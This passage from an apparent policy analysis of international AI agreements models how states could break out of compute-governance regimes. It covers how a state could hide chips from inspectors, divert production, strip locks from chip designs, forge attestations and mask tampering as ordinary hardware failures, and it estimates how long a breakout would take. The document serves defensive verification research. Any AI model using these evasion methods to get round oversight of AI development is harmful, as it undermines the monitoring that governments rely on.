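| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This fits the range that Petrie and Aarne use. With 2.3-fold annual growth, the legacy share would be about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. With 2.6-fold annual growth, it would reach those levels about four to six months sooner.

However, dilution doesn't remove any chips. If the state with 50,000 legacy chips expanded its fleet 2.3-fold a year, it would have the equivalent of 1.4 million chips after four years. The legacy chips would be only 4% of that fleet, but they could still finish the same forbidden run in 174 days.

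The small share of old chips is reassuring if other governments mainly want the agreement to stop a state from overtaking them, because 50,000 old chips can't compete with millions of new ones. But if they fear a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons, the share doesn't matter, because the state needs only a certain amount of computing, however much everyone else has.

Agreements to limit AI mostly target dangerous capabilities, but they often restrict new chips too. Koopmanschap and Barten list production caps among the measures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would also halt any factory that inspectors couldn't track. The bottom row of the table shows a complete freeze on production. In that case, no new governed chips reduce the old chips' share of the total, and the old stock shrinks only as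 chips fail or their owners retire them.

### How long accelerators last

Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figures are controversial, and that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

Meta's Llama 3 training run had about one hardware fault per accelerator every six or seven years, which gives a rough idea of the failure rate. If every fault destroyed the accelerator, half would have failed after about four and a half years. If only one fault in ten did, 93% would still work after five years. Neither calculation allows for ageing, which probably makes failures more common in older chips.

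The stock is also very young because it has grown so fast. Sales for 2022 and 2023 in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Although these figures omit some makers, scrapping every accelerator sold before 2024 would still remove only around 3% of the stock at the end of 2026.

If chip production stopped, the computing power already installed would shrink little for the first few years. If each chip lasts exactly five years and the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year, 85% of the computing power would remain after three years, 62% after four, and none after five.

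A freeze might also keep chips in use longer. Companies often retire working accelerators because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but in a freeze there would be no newer ones. A state planning a breakout could keep some of its chips in storage, switched off, or repair them with parts from broken ones. A retired chip isn't necessarily gone either, since its owner may have sold it.

### Retrofits

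Adding a governance mechanism to an existing chip avoids the wait for a new design. Petrie's firmware licence would be the quickest retrofit, but older and weaker chips may lack the security features it needs.

A manufacturer would also have to sign the new firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that this might be the maker of another component on the accelerator rather than the main chip designer. For China's domestic chips, though, someone would have to persuade Chinese manufacturers to sign it.

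New hardware could do more. A guarantee processor might plug into a spare expansion slot, and Petrie and Aarne note that the trays in Nvidia's 72-chip rack have eight slots for drives, some of which may be empty. Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly, so the processor could check what the chip was working on. But the data would pass through other components, where a sophisticated owner might falsify it. Nvidia's confidential computing also currently blocks this kind of access, so Nvidia might have to change it.

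Replacing the network card would put the guarantee processor in the path of the data, but the card would need an enclosure. A state that breached openly could remove any card or enclosure whose removal didn't destroy the chip. If technicians needed two hours to strip the equipment from a server with eight accelerators, 200 working at a time could free 50,000 chips in less than three days. The defeat time for legacy chips would then be about three days, up from zero.

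### Gathering chips into inspected sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have its members find existing accelerators, move them into monitored facilities and check how they were being used. This approach doesn't rely on the chips having governance mechanisms. Intelligence agencies and police would search for the chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Once the chips were in the facilities, inspectors would first establish whether each group of them was training new models or only running existing ones.

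The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested something similar in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. The United States and China would move nearly all their accelerators to licensed data centres, and each country could send auditors to inspect the other's centres. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in enormous data centres and the others through customer records.

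Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. That search covered only large sites and public sources, and governments with access to company records and power meters should do far better. But smuggled chips may make up a third of China's computing power, and estimates of their number are uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents. Chinese officials could probably find many of these chips if they wanted to, because selling them is legal inside China and dealers don't have to hide from the police.

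Gathering chips under inspection gives other governments a warning, because they would quickly notice if a state expelled the inspectors. It does much less to delay the state afterwards. The chips are still on its territory, installed, powered and connected, and have no governance features to block their use, so it could start training AI models within hours.

### What the missing 1.5% could train

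Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A suggests that a cheating state would hide 1.5% of its own computing power. The table shows how long the hidden chips would take to complete each of two training runs. As in the earlier example, each H100-equivalent performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. The figures for the end of 2026 assume a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents and the national shares given above. The larger run is the size of xAI's Grok 4, the largest run of known size listed by Epoch AI.

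| Hidden 1.5% | H100-equivalents | Run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations | Run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2025 | 28,000 | 310 days | 517 days |
| China, end of 2026 | 75,000 | 116 days | 193 days |
| United States, end of 2026 | 540,000 | 16 days | 27 days |

Even the smallest of these stocks would pass the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ operations in about a day.

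The AI Futures Project is less worried about the missing chips. It calculates that they would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. This is compatible with the table, because an intelligence explosion would take a long research programme, not just one training run. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A Chinese project with 75,000 would have less computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2023, and would have to divide it between experiments and training.

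Still, forecasts over a decade are uncertain. A state that began with a model just below the dangerous level would need less research than one that began with a weaker model, and better algorithms would make the hidden chips more useful every year. The estimate also depends on the search succeeding. If the two governments found only 95% of China's chips, the hidden project would have 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and could finish the smaller run in 35 days.

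Hiding 1.5% does not seem very hard. At the end of 2025, it would have required 28,000 chips, about 4% of those already smuggled into China. China could have split them among three data centres of less than 10 megawatts each, which satellites might miss. But it would also have had to keep the staff quiet and disguise the electricity use, and each extra site would have increased the risk of a leak.

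### Destroying or exchanging legacy chips

Of these remedies, only destroying the chips still works after the inspectors leave. Destruction is also easy to verify, since inspectors can check serial numbers and watch the chips being shredded without learning anything about the owner's models.

Iran shipped its enriched uranium abroad, but AI chips are less suitable for this because a country that received its rival's chips could plug them in and use them. The chips would have to go to a neutral country that both sides trusted.

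One objection to destroying the chips is the cost. China had the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would be worth $57 billion at $30,000 each, although newer chips provide the same computing for less. Another objection is that owners also use the chips for things an agreement would permit, such as running existing models for customers.

Owners would lose less if they received a governed chip for each legacy chip they handed in. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents during 2026, eight months of that year's production could replace all the chips that existed at the start of the year. Manufacturers would first need a design for a governed chip, and an agreement that froze production would need an exception for replacements.

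Destroying only some of a state's legacy chips adds disproportionately little delay. In the earlier example, a state with 50,000 legacy chips and 100,000 governed chips that each take 40 hours to unlock needs 148 days for its breakout. Destroying half of the legacy chips would lengthen that to 225 days, and destroying all of them would lengthen it to 380. The second half adds about twice as much delay as the first because a state with no legacy chips has to wait for its technicians to unlock the governed ones.

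## Making new chips without governance features

A state that has handed in its legacy chips and can't unlock its governed ones could still make new accelerators with no lock. It could get them in three ways:

- It could manufacture a domestic design that never had a governance mechanism.
- It could delete the mechanism from the plans of a governed chip and manufacture the changed version.
- It could take finished parts off the production line before anyone adds the enclosure or the guarantee processor.

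### From design to data centre

Engineers first design the chip's circuits. A mask maker then produces the *masks*, which are plates patterned with the design. A factory uses them to print the design, one layer at a time, onto *wafers* (discs of silicon that each hold dozens of large chips). Memory makers meanwhile produce stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant joins the chips to the memory and tests them, and technicians build the packaged chips into servers.

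Chipmakers publish few figures for how long it takes to make a new chip. In a model of Huawei's production, Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the accelerator that uses it. The table applies the same five months to the main chip. The division of those months between steps is a rough assumption, as are the times for design, masks and assembly.

| Step | Existing unrestricted design | Changed version of a governed design | Diverted parts |
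|---|---|---|---|
| Design | none | 1–3 months | none |
| Masks | none, if the old set survives | 1–2 months | none |
| Wafers, with memory in parallel | 3 months | 3 months | none |
| Packaging and testing | 2 months | 2 months | 0–2 months |
| Assembly and installation | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 6 months | 8–11 months | 1–3 months |
| Slowest step | wafers | wafers | packaging, if needed |

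A state without a suitable chip design or an advanced factory would need years to get one. For a state that has both, wafer processing is usually the slowest step, and it is hard to speed up because each wafer's layers must be built in order. Buying more workstations can help a state unlock chips faster, but adding a second factory would increase the number of chips made without finishing the first ones sooner.

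The "existing unrestricted design" column matters because every accelerator on sale today lacks a lock, and the factories have the masks. If an agreement required locks on new chips but left the old masks in storage, a state could start using them again the day it broke the agreement. Inspectors should therefore destroy or seal those masks.

### Deleting the lock from the plans

A governance mechanism that is very hard to remove from a finished chip may be easy to leave out of a new one. An engineer with the design files could delete all the circuits of Petrie's off-switch once, and every chip made with the new masks would lack them.

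A state that stole a chip design would still need a factory that can make it. Engineers lay out a chip for one manufacturing process, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't print transistors nearly as densely as TSMC. If China stole the plans for a governed Nvidia chip, its engineers would have to redo much of the layout, so they might do better to use a Chinese design.

Changing the chip's design is more useful to a government with power over both the designer and the factory, but that government could probably order new firmware within weeks. It would need new masks only if the parties had split the signing keys or put the lock entirely into the silicon.

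The change would also be hard to keep secret, because designers, mask makers, production engineers and testers would all handle it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as two of its six layers of verification, but warns that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A state with loyal staff could therefore keep the change secret for longer.

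### Diverting parts

Diversion works only against mechanisms that the manufacturer adds late in production. If the mechanism is built into the accelerator's own silicon, a stolen chip still has it. Early versions of flexHEG would be more vulnerable to diversion because they rely on a separate network card and an enclosure.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. At that rate, a thief could get 50,000 H100-equivalents by taking all of the output for 19 hours or 1% of it for about 80 days. Inspectors might struggle to notice a 1% loss if they relied on the factory's own figures for faulty chips.

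Huawei's recent history shows that this can happen on a large scale. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024, despite US export controls. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US restrictions took effect. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

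Most of that memory came from stockpiling before the rules changed, and a state that expected an AI agreement could do the same. A register of accelerators would not include loose memory stacks and unpackaged chips, so inspectors would need to count those too.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Outside the countries that supply Nvidia, only China designs and manufactures accelerators in large numbers. Huawei is the largest Chinese designer, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

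Epoch AI's full report puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend accelerators, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Half of the accelerators are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory and are better suited to part of the work of running finished models than to training. Another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Each of those has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so together they equal about 120,000 H100s.

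High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits China's production of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects the country's stockpile of foreign-made HBM to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce the equivalent of only about a million H100 chips in 2028 if it used Chinese HBM alone.

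SMIC makes the Ascend 950's processors without extreme-ultraviolet machines, on a process with about half the transistor density of the one Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei built the 950 from two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C.

A standard wafer has room for about 143 pieces of 400 square millimetres. At a defect rate that Epoch AI uses as an illustration, about 35% of them would work, enough for 25 accelerators. SMIC would then need roughly 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month, to make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

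Huawei doesn't have many chips to spare. It shelved its overseas rollout because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If it sent a large share of its output to a secret project, its customers would notice the shortage.

### Whether Ascend chips can train a frontier model

Some of the best-known evidence is about running models, which is easier than training them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, already handles substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chip, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

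The evidence is mixed on how well Huawei's Ascend chips can train large models. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. But Huawei says it has since trained a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on the older Ascend 910B (Open Source For You, *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that a Huawei-led team also used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for the later stages of training a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model.

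Experts disagree about Huawei's software. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes Huawei's ecosystem as "already mature" and predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. For a breakout estimate, it seems safest to assume that Ascend chips are adequate, though less efficient than their specifications suggest.

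China also has data centres large enough for the forbidden run in the earlier example. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The site has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, but it could finish the run in about 107 days if Ascend chips were as efficient in practice as on paper.

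Ascend chips need a lot of electricity, which makes them harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site's IT power at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A secret site with Ascend chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s would therefore draw about 21 megawatts, twice as much as one that used H100s.

### Months of output

New chips arrive gradually, so a state would start training with a few and add more. Suppose $p$ H100-equivalents arrive each month and each performs $r$ operations a month. After $t$ months they have performed $rpt^2/2$ operations, so a run of $F$ operations takes

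$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2F}{rp}}.$$

At the speed assumed throughout, $r$ is about $10^{21}$. The table uses the same forbidden run, with $F = 3 \times 10^{26}$. The last column gives the work per chip at which the state with 100,000 governed chips and 200 workstations would take equally long to break out by unlocking those chips or by starting new wafers.

| Huawei's output | H100-equivalents a year | Months, if unrestricted chips are already arriving | Months, if the state has to start new wafers | Equivalent unlocking work per chip |
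|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 20 hours |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 7.6 | 13.6 | 47 hours |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 2.6 | 8.6 | 19 hours |
| 2030, optimistic expansion | 12 million | 0.8 | 6.8 | 12 hours |

The last row is the low end of a rough calculation by Epoch AI, which assumes that China's memory industry expands very quickly.

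The six months before the first new chips are ready make up much of the delay in every row. If an agreement left China's factories alone and covered only imported chips, China would not have to wait those six months.

Even at the lowest output in the table, newly arriving chips would exceed the $10^{24}$-operation limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence within two weeks.

If Ascend chips delivered only half their rated performance in training, the time needed would rise from 7.6 months to 10.7. The increase is less than half because more chips would arrive during the run.

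The six-month wait also depends on the state installing its chips quickly. Cottier and Bye assume four months between the sale of an Ascend chip and its use in a data centre. A state with an empty building ready could probably take less time, but one that had to build it first might wait longer for the building than for the chips.

### Article VI of the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out factory controls in Article VI. Inspectors would follow AI chips from the production of the processors and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared data centre.

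Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would consider how likely the buyer was to divert the equipment or leave the agreement. According to the commentary, chips last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. A country could join, build up its chip industry, and then withdraw.

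The council could also cap annual production to stop members from building up spare capacity for a breakout. By the formula above, cutting a state's output to a quarter doubles the time it needs to train on newly arriving chips. If China's output from domestic HBM in 2028 were 250,000 H100-equivalents instead of a million, China would need 5.2 months instead of 2.6 after the first chips arrived.

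Article VI doesn't require locks on the new chips, and Article VII lists them as one of several ways to check how chips are used. If the parties chose other methods, the factories would keep producing chips that worked as well after a breach as before it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests closing this gap by requiring governance mechanisms in new AI chips and checking that they match the agreed specification.

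### Watching the factories

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers several ways a state could make chips in secret. It could smuggle them out of a declared factory, install undeclared machines there, or build a secret factory. A secret factory seems the least likely today. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that advanced factories are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to stay true for several years.

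Controls on lithography machines help to limit a state's ability to make chips without governance features. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should let chipmaking equipment spread only to places that would probably comply with a later agreement. But SMIC already produces Huawei's processors without the most advanced machines, so these controls would limit the number and quality of chips China could make without stopping production. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

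At declared factories, inspectors could count wafers. SMIC would need about 4,000 wafers to make 50,000 H100-equivalents, and those wafers would fit into 160 standard boxes. TSMC might need only about 1,000 to make 50,000 H100s. The draft treaty cites as a precedent a 1987 US–Soviet missile agreement that let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a factory. Those inspectors had to check only vehicles large enough to carry a missile, whereas a single lorry could carry all 160 boxes of wafers.

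A chipmaker could also hide working chips by overstating its defect rate. Suppose 40% of the pieces on SMIC's 43,000 wafers worked, but SMIC reported 35% and kept the difference. The hidden pieces would be enough for about 150,000 accelerators a year, equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s. To guard against this, inspectors would have to watch failed pieces being destroyed or test some of them independently.

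Counting HBM stacks is a second way to estimate how many accelerators a state could make. Each Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, uses four stacks, so 50,000 H100-equivalents would need about 100,000 chips and 400,000 stacks. As long as HBM is the scarcest part, a state that hid extra processors would still have trouble turning them into accelerators for training.

Inspectors would also have to check that finished chips contained the agreed lock, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes. The simplest test would be to switch on a random sample of chips without licences. If any chip kept computing, its lock would be missing or broken. This test wouldn't catch a chip with a hidden override that only the state could activate, so inspectors would need to compare some chips with the plans, as described earlier.

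*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists that comparison as an open research problem. The small features that make the comparison difficult also make it harder for attackers to find a chip's security circuits, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

### How many years locks can hold

Locks on imported chips may become much less useful as a rival's own chip industry grows. Ansari warns that the most useful mechanisms could take so long to develop and deploy that chip production would be less concentrated by then. On the schedule in the previous section, flexHEG would displace ordinary accelerators between late 2030 and late 2034. If China's memory industry had by then expanded as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's factories could produce enough unrestricted chips for the example run in less than a month, so even an unbreakable lock on every imported chip would barely delay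 that run.

So locks seem unable to restrain a state for many years if it can freely make its own chips. Whether it can depends on what the agreement does about factories. Scher and Thiergart treat a secure supply chain as a condition for on-chip location checks, and the same condition applies to locks. If inspectors ensured that every new chip had a working lock, and destroyed the old masks, a state that openly broke the agreement would have to start again with new wafers. It would then wait at least six months for its first unrestricted chips, however many years the agreement had lasted.

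A slower expansion would also keep locks useful for longer. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would still be about 1% of Nvidia's, which might reassure governments that mainly fear being overtaken.

### Which states would choose this route

For the United States, making new chips would probably take longer than unlocking existing ones. In the earlier example, the government could order Nvidia to unlock its chips and finish a run in about 116 days, even without secret preparation. New chips would take at least six months just to reach a data centre, and many of the parts would have to come from Taiwan and South Korea. The choice would be less clear if the parties had split Nvidia's signing keys.

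Whether China could break out faster by attacking governed chips or by making new ones depends on how much work it has done in advance. If Chinese engineers already had a reliable four-hour attack on governed Nvidia chips, they could break out in 129 days, sooner than in any case in the table where the state has to start new wafers. If they first had to spend a year looking for a flaw, they would need 494 days, and making new chips would be quicker, taking about 270 days with all of Huawei's 2026 sources of memory or about 410 with Chinese HBM alone. If Huawei were still making unrestricted chips when the breach began, it could finish in about 85 days with all of those sources, or 230 with Chinese HBM alone.

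Taiwan and South Korea have advanced chip factories but would still need a suitable design and some foreign parts. States such as India and Saudi Arabia would first have to build almost the whole industry. Defeating the governance mechanisms in chips they already own would be faster for these states, unless the mechanisms could withstand attacks for several years.

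## Open defeat as a warning of breakout

A state that openly defeats its chip mechanisms warns other governments that a breakout may be under way. In the worked example, unlocking the fleet chip by chip adds only 42 days to the forbidden run, bringing the total to 129 days. Other governments would have nearly all of that time to respond if they noticed the breach on the first day. How soon they noticed would depend on what the state could hide.

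### What other governments would see

The times in the table are rough, and follow from how each check works.

| Sign | When others could see it | How a state could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stop sending attestations or answering location checks | Seconds to days, depending on how often they report | Forge the replies |
| The owner stops requesting licences | When current licences expire, so days to months | Keep requesting licences it no longer needs |
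| The state turns inspectors away | The same day | Admit them to declared sites and work elsewhere |
| Cameras go dark | Within minutes | Feed them false pictures |
| Chips leave the building | At once on camera, otherwise at the next count | Report them as broken or lost |
| Chips lose power during physical work | When inspectors next read the chips' logs | Describe the work as repairs |
| Enclosures show damage | When an inspector examines one | Repair the marks |
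| The state gathers specialists and laboratory equipment | Possibly months before the breach | Use existing laboratories and buy in small lots |

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately, because it needs no new hardware. In *Part III* of the flexHEG reports, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose power logs, and the owner would have to explain every gap in them. They also expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, and for new buildings with no obvious purpose.

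A stop in licence requests is a poor warning of breakout. A state can keep sending requests after it no longer needs licences. Even if it stopped, with 90-day licences the forbidden run would end before anyone noticed that a request was missing.

A class break would produce few of the other signs, and if the state could also forge attestations, other governments might see nothing until the model was finished. The per-chip attack in the worked example takes 1,200 chips, or 150 eight-chip servers, out of service every day. Either attack might not be visible while the state is preparing it.

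### North Korea in 2002

North Korea had frozen its nuclear facilities at Yongbyon under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. In November 2002 the United States and its partners suspended the fuel oil they supplied under the agreement because they suspected a secret enrichment programme. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the facilities. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, urged North Korea the same day not to remove or impede the seals or cameras, according to the IAEA's report to its board.

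On 21 December North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor (IAEA 2002). It then removed the seals from a pond that held some 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium (IAEA). By 24 December it had also cut seals at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants (IAEA). An IAEA official recalled that the North Koreans covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, though inspectors recovered the recordings from all 15 cameras. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in a letter of 27 December (PBS 2002), and the IAEA scheduled their departure for 31 December.

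The open breach therefore took 19 days from the first notice to the inspectors' departure. ElBaradei planned to ask an emergency board meeting on 6 January to demand that monitoring resume, and to take the matter to the UN Security Council if it did not, according to IAEA's *News Update on North Korea, 30 December 2002* (2002). North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January. The board referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February, but the council took no action that spring. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, nearly four years after the warning.

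### Iran in 2022

Iran removed only some of the IAEA's monitoring equipment. On 8 June 2022 the agency's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites, and Iran said it had shut down two monitoring devices. The next day the agency announced that Iran was removing 27 cameras (Gambrell 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*). Inspectors themselves took down some of the cameras and left them in Iran under seal, along with their data (Murphy 2022, Reuters). About 40 cameras stayed in place under a separate agreement (World Nuclear News, *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*).

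The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had three to four weeks to restore the cameras before their loss would deal "a fatal blow" to efforts to revive the 2015 nuclear deal, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Part 3: JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. Iran did not restore them in time, and the negotiators never revived the deal. Three years later, in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

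The removal mainly left a gap in what inspectors knew about Iran's centrifuge production. It did not show that Iran was building a bomb. The IAEA had already lost part of its record of that production after an incident at a workshop in Karaj in June 2021, and it could not rule out production there before new cameras arrived that December (IAEA 2022).

A gap in inspections would be worse in an AI agreement. Inspectors who returned after a month could count the chips again, but they might not learn what the chips had done. If the state had a class break ready, it could complete about a third of the forbidden run in those 30 days, copy the partly trained model to a few disks, and hide them.

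### How many chips inspectors need to examine

Before an open breach, a state might secretly tamper with some chips. Inspectors notice only if they pick a tampered chip and recognise what has happened to it. Let $p$ be the share of chips the state has tampered with, $d$ the chance that an inspector recognises tampering, and $n$ the number of chips examined. Each examination exposes the state with probability $pd$, so the chance of at least one detection is

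$$1-(1-pd)^n.$$

Suppose that a state tampers with 500 of its 100,000 chips, so that $p$ is 0.5%, and that inspectors examine 1,000 at random.

| Chance of recognising a tampered chip ($d$) | Chance of detection | Examinations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.3% | about 600 |
| 50% | 91.8% | about 1,200 |
| 10% | 39.4% | about 6,000 |
| 1% | 4.9% | about 60,000 |

Halving $d$ lowers the chance of detection as much as halving the number of tampered chips, and the Los Alamos seal tests suggest that $d$ could be very low for ordinary seals. The formula also treats examinations as independent. But if the state has a method that leaves no mark inspectors know how to find, $d$ is zero for every chip and a larger sample doesn't help.

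But 500 chips would need more than 47 years to finish the forbidden run. A state that tampered with 10,000 chips would face a 63% chance of detection even if inspectors recognised only one tampered chip in 100. Small numbers of compromised chips matter more for other violations. Aarne and Petrie point out that a few could be enough to modify an existing model, and that a single one might let a state copy a powerful model out of the monitored system.

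Inspectors may not need near-certain detection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that deterring covert cheating depends on the likelihood of detection multiplied by how bad the consequences would be, so a 39% chance of detection might be enough if the consequences were severe.

### False alarms

Chips also stop communicating when they break. Meta's Llama 3 figures, used earlier, come from a single training run. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024) reports 11 months of data from two other Meta clusters, with about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs between them. One cluster had about 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the other about 2.3. At those rates, a fleet of 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers would have between 29 and 81 server failures a day.

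The per-chip attack would add 150 silent servers a day, so inspectors would notice it almost immediately. A patient state could instead take out only ten extra servers a day, which would look like ordinary variation, and work on 8,000 chips over 100 days. To detect this, inspectors would need to know the normal failure rate to within about 12%, which is difficult when the failure rates of two clusters run by the same company differ almost threefold. The state would still have to return the chips to service with convincing attestations.

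Chips that never come back are a bigger concern. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could divert chips to a secret data centre and claim that they had gone missing, which is plausible only if some chips really do go missing. By overstating annual losses by two percentage points, a state with 100,000 chips could hide 2,000 a year. On the figures used earlier, China will have about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, so it could hide 100,000 in the same way. Supervised destruction of failed chips would remove most of this cover.

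A power cut or a severed cable can stop all signals from a site, just as an open breach would. If such failures happened ten times a year across all the monitored sites and a real breach happened once in 20 years, only about one in 200 of these signal losses would be a breach. Governments could tell them apart by looking for a second sign. If the inspectors on site can still telephone their headquarters and walk through the building, the cause is probably a power cut or a severed cable.

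Waiting a day for that confirmation matters little when the forbidden run takes 129 days, but much more if a breakout takes two weeks, which is one of the possibilities raised in the best-known plan for a mutual halt.

### Plan A's mutual halt

Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario described earlier, aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Besides the inspections, it would let the United States and China each stop the other's chips.

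Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, describes the arrangement in its July 2026 critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country detected a breach, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres.

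The messages would work like short-term licences issued by a rival. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the technology might not be ready in time, so the two countries could begin with cruder kill switches.

Forethought worries mainly that Plan A pauses software while computing keeps growing, by about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other side would have to detect the breach and respond within that time. Forethought also warns that a cheating state could have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism on its chips, so that stopping the messages would achieve nothing.

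The table shows how much the messages would add if they stopped on the day of the breach. It uses the AI Futures Project's relation between computing and speed, and the two kinds of attack from the worked example: a class break that takes three days to install and a per-chip attack that takes 83 days to unlock the whole fleet.

| Year of breach | No lock | Class break | Per-chip attack |
|---|---|---|---|
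| 2030 | 365 days | 366 days | 399 days |
| 2033 | 15 days | 16 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 15 hours | 1.6 days | 6 days |

Against a class break, the halt adds almost no time until the fleet is enormous, and even then only about a day. Against a per-chip attack, it nearly triples the time available in 2033. The table may understate this benefit, because a larger fleet takes longer to unlock. If the number of chips grew 100-fold and the state still had only 200 workstations, the 41 days would become about 270. But much of the growth would probably come from faster chips rather than more chips, and a state could buy more workstations.

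A lock can be weaker under Plan A than under most agreements, because it has to hold only until the other side destroys the data centre. Technicians in Mongolia would be unlikely to get 83 days to work undisturbed. But Forethought thinks a cheating state might fly in troops to defend the site, and that a delay of even a few days could be fatal.

China could test American chips by withholding messages from a random sample, but this would miss a hidden bypass, as would tests of new chips.

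Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, at least initially, in which countries stop adding computing power and let software improve slowly. This would keep a breakout slow even if nobody could trust the chips' governance mechanisms. But new software leaks to secret projects more easily than new hardware, and may be harder to make safe.

### Gan's shrinking window

Gan studies a similar problem without locks. In the model described at the start, a follower's secret project needs less time to catch up with a paused leader as both countries add computing. Cooperation fails once this time, the response window, falls below 6.89 months.

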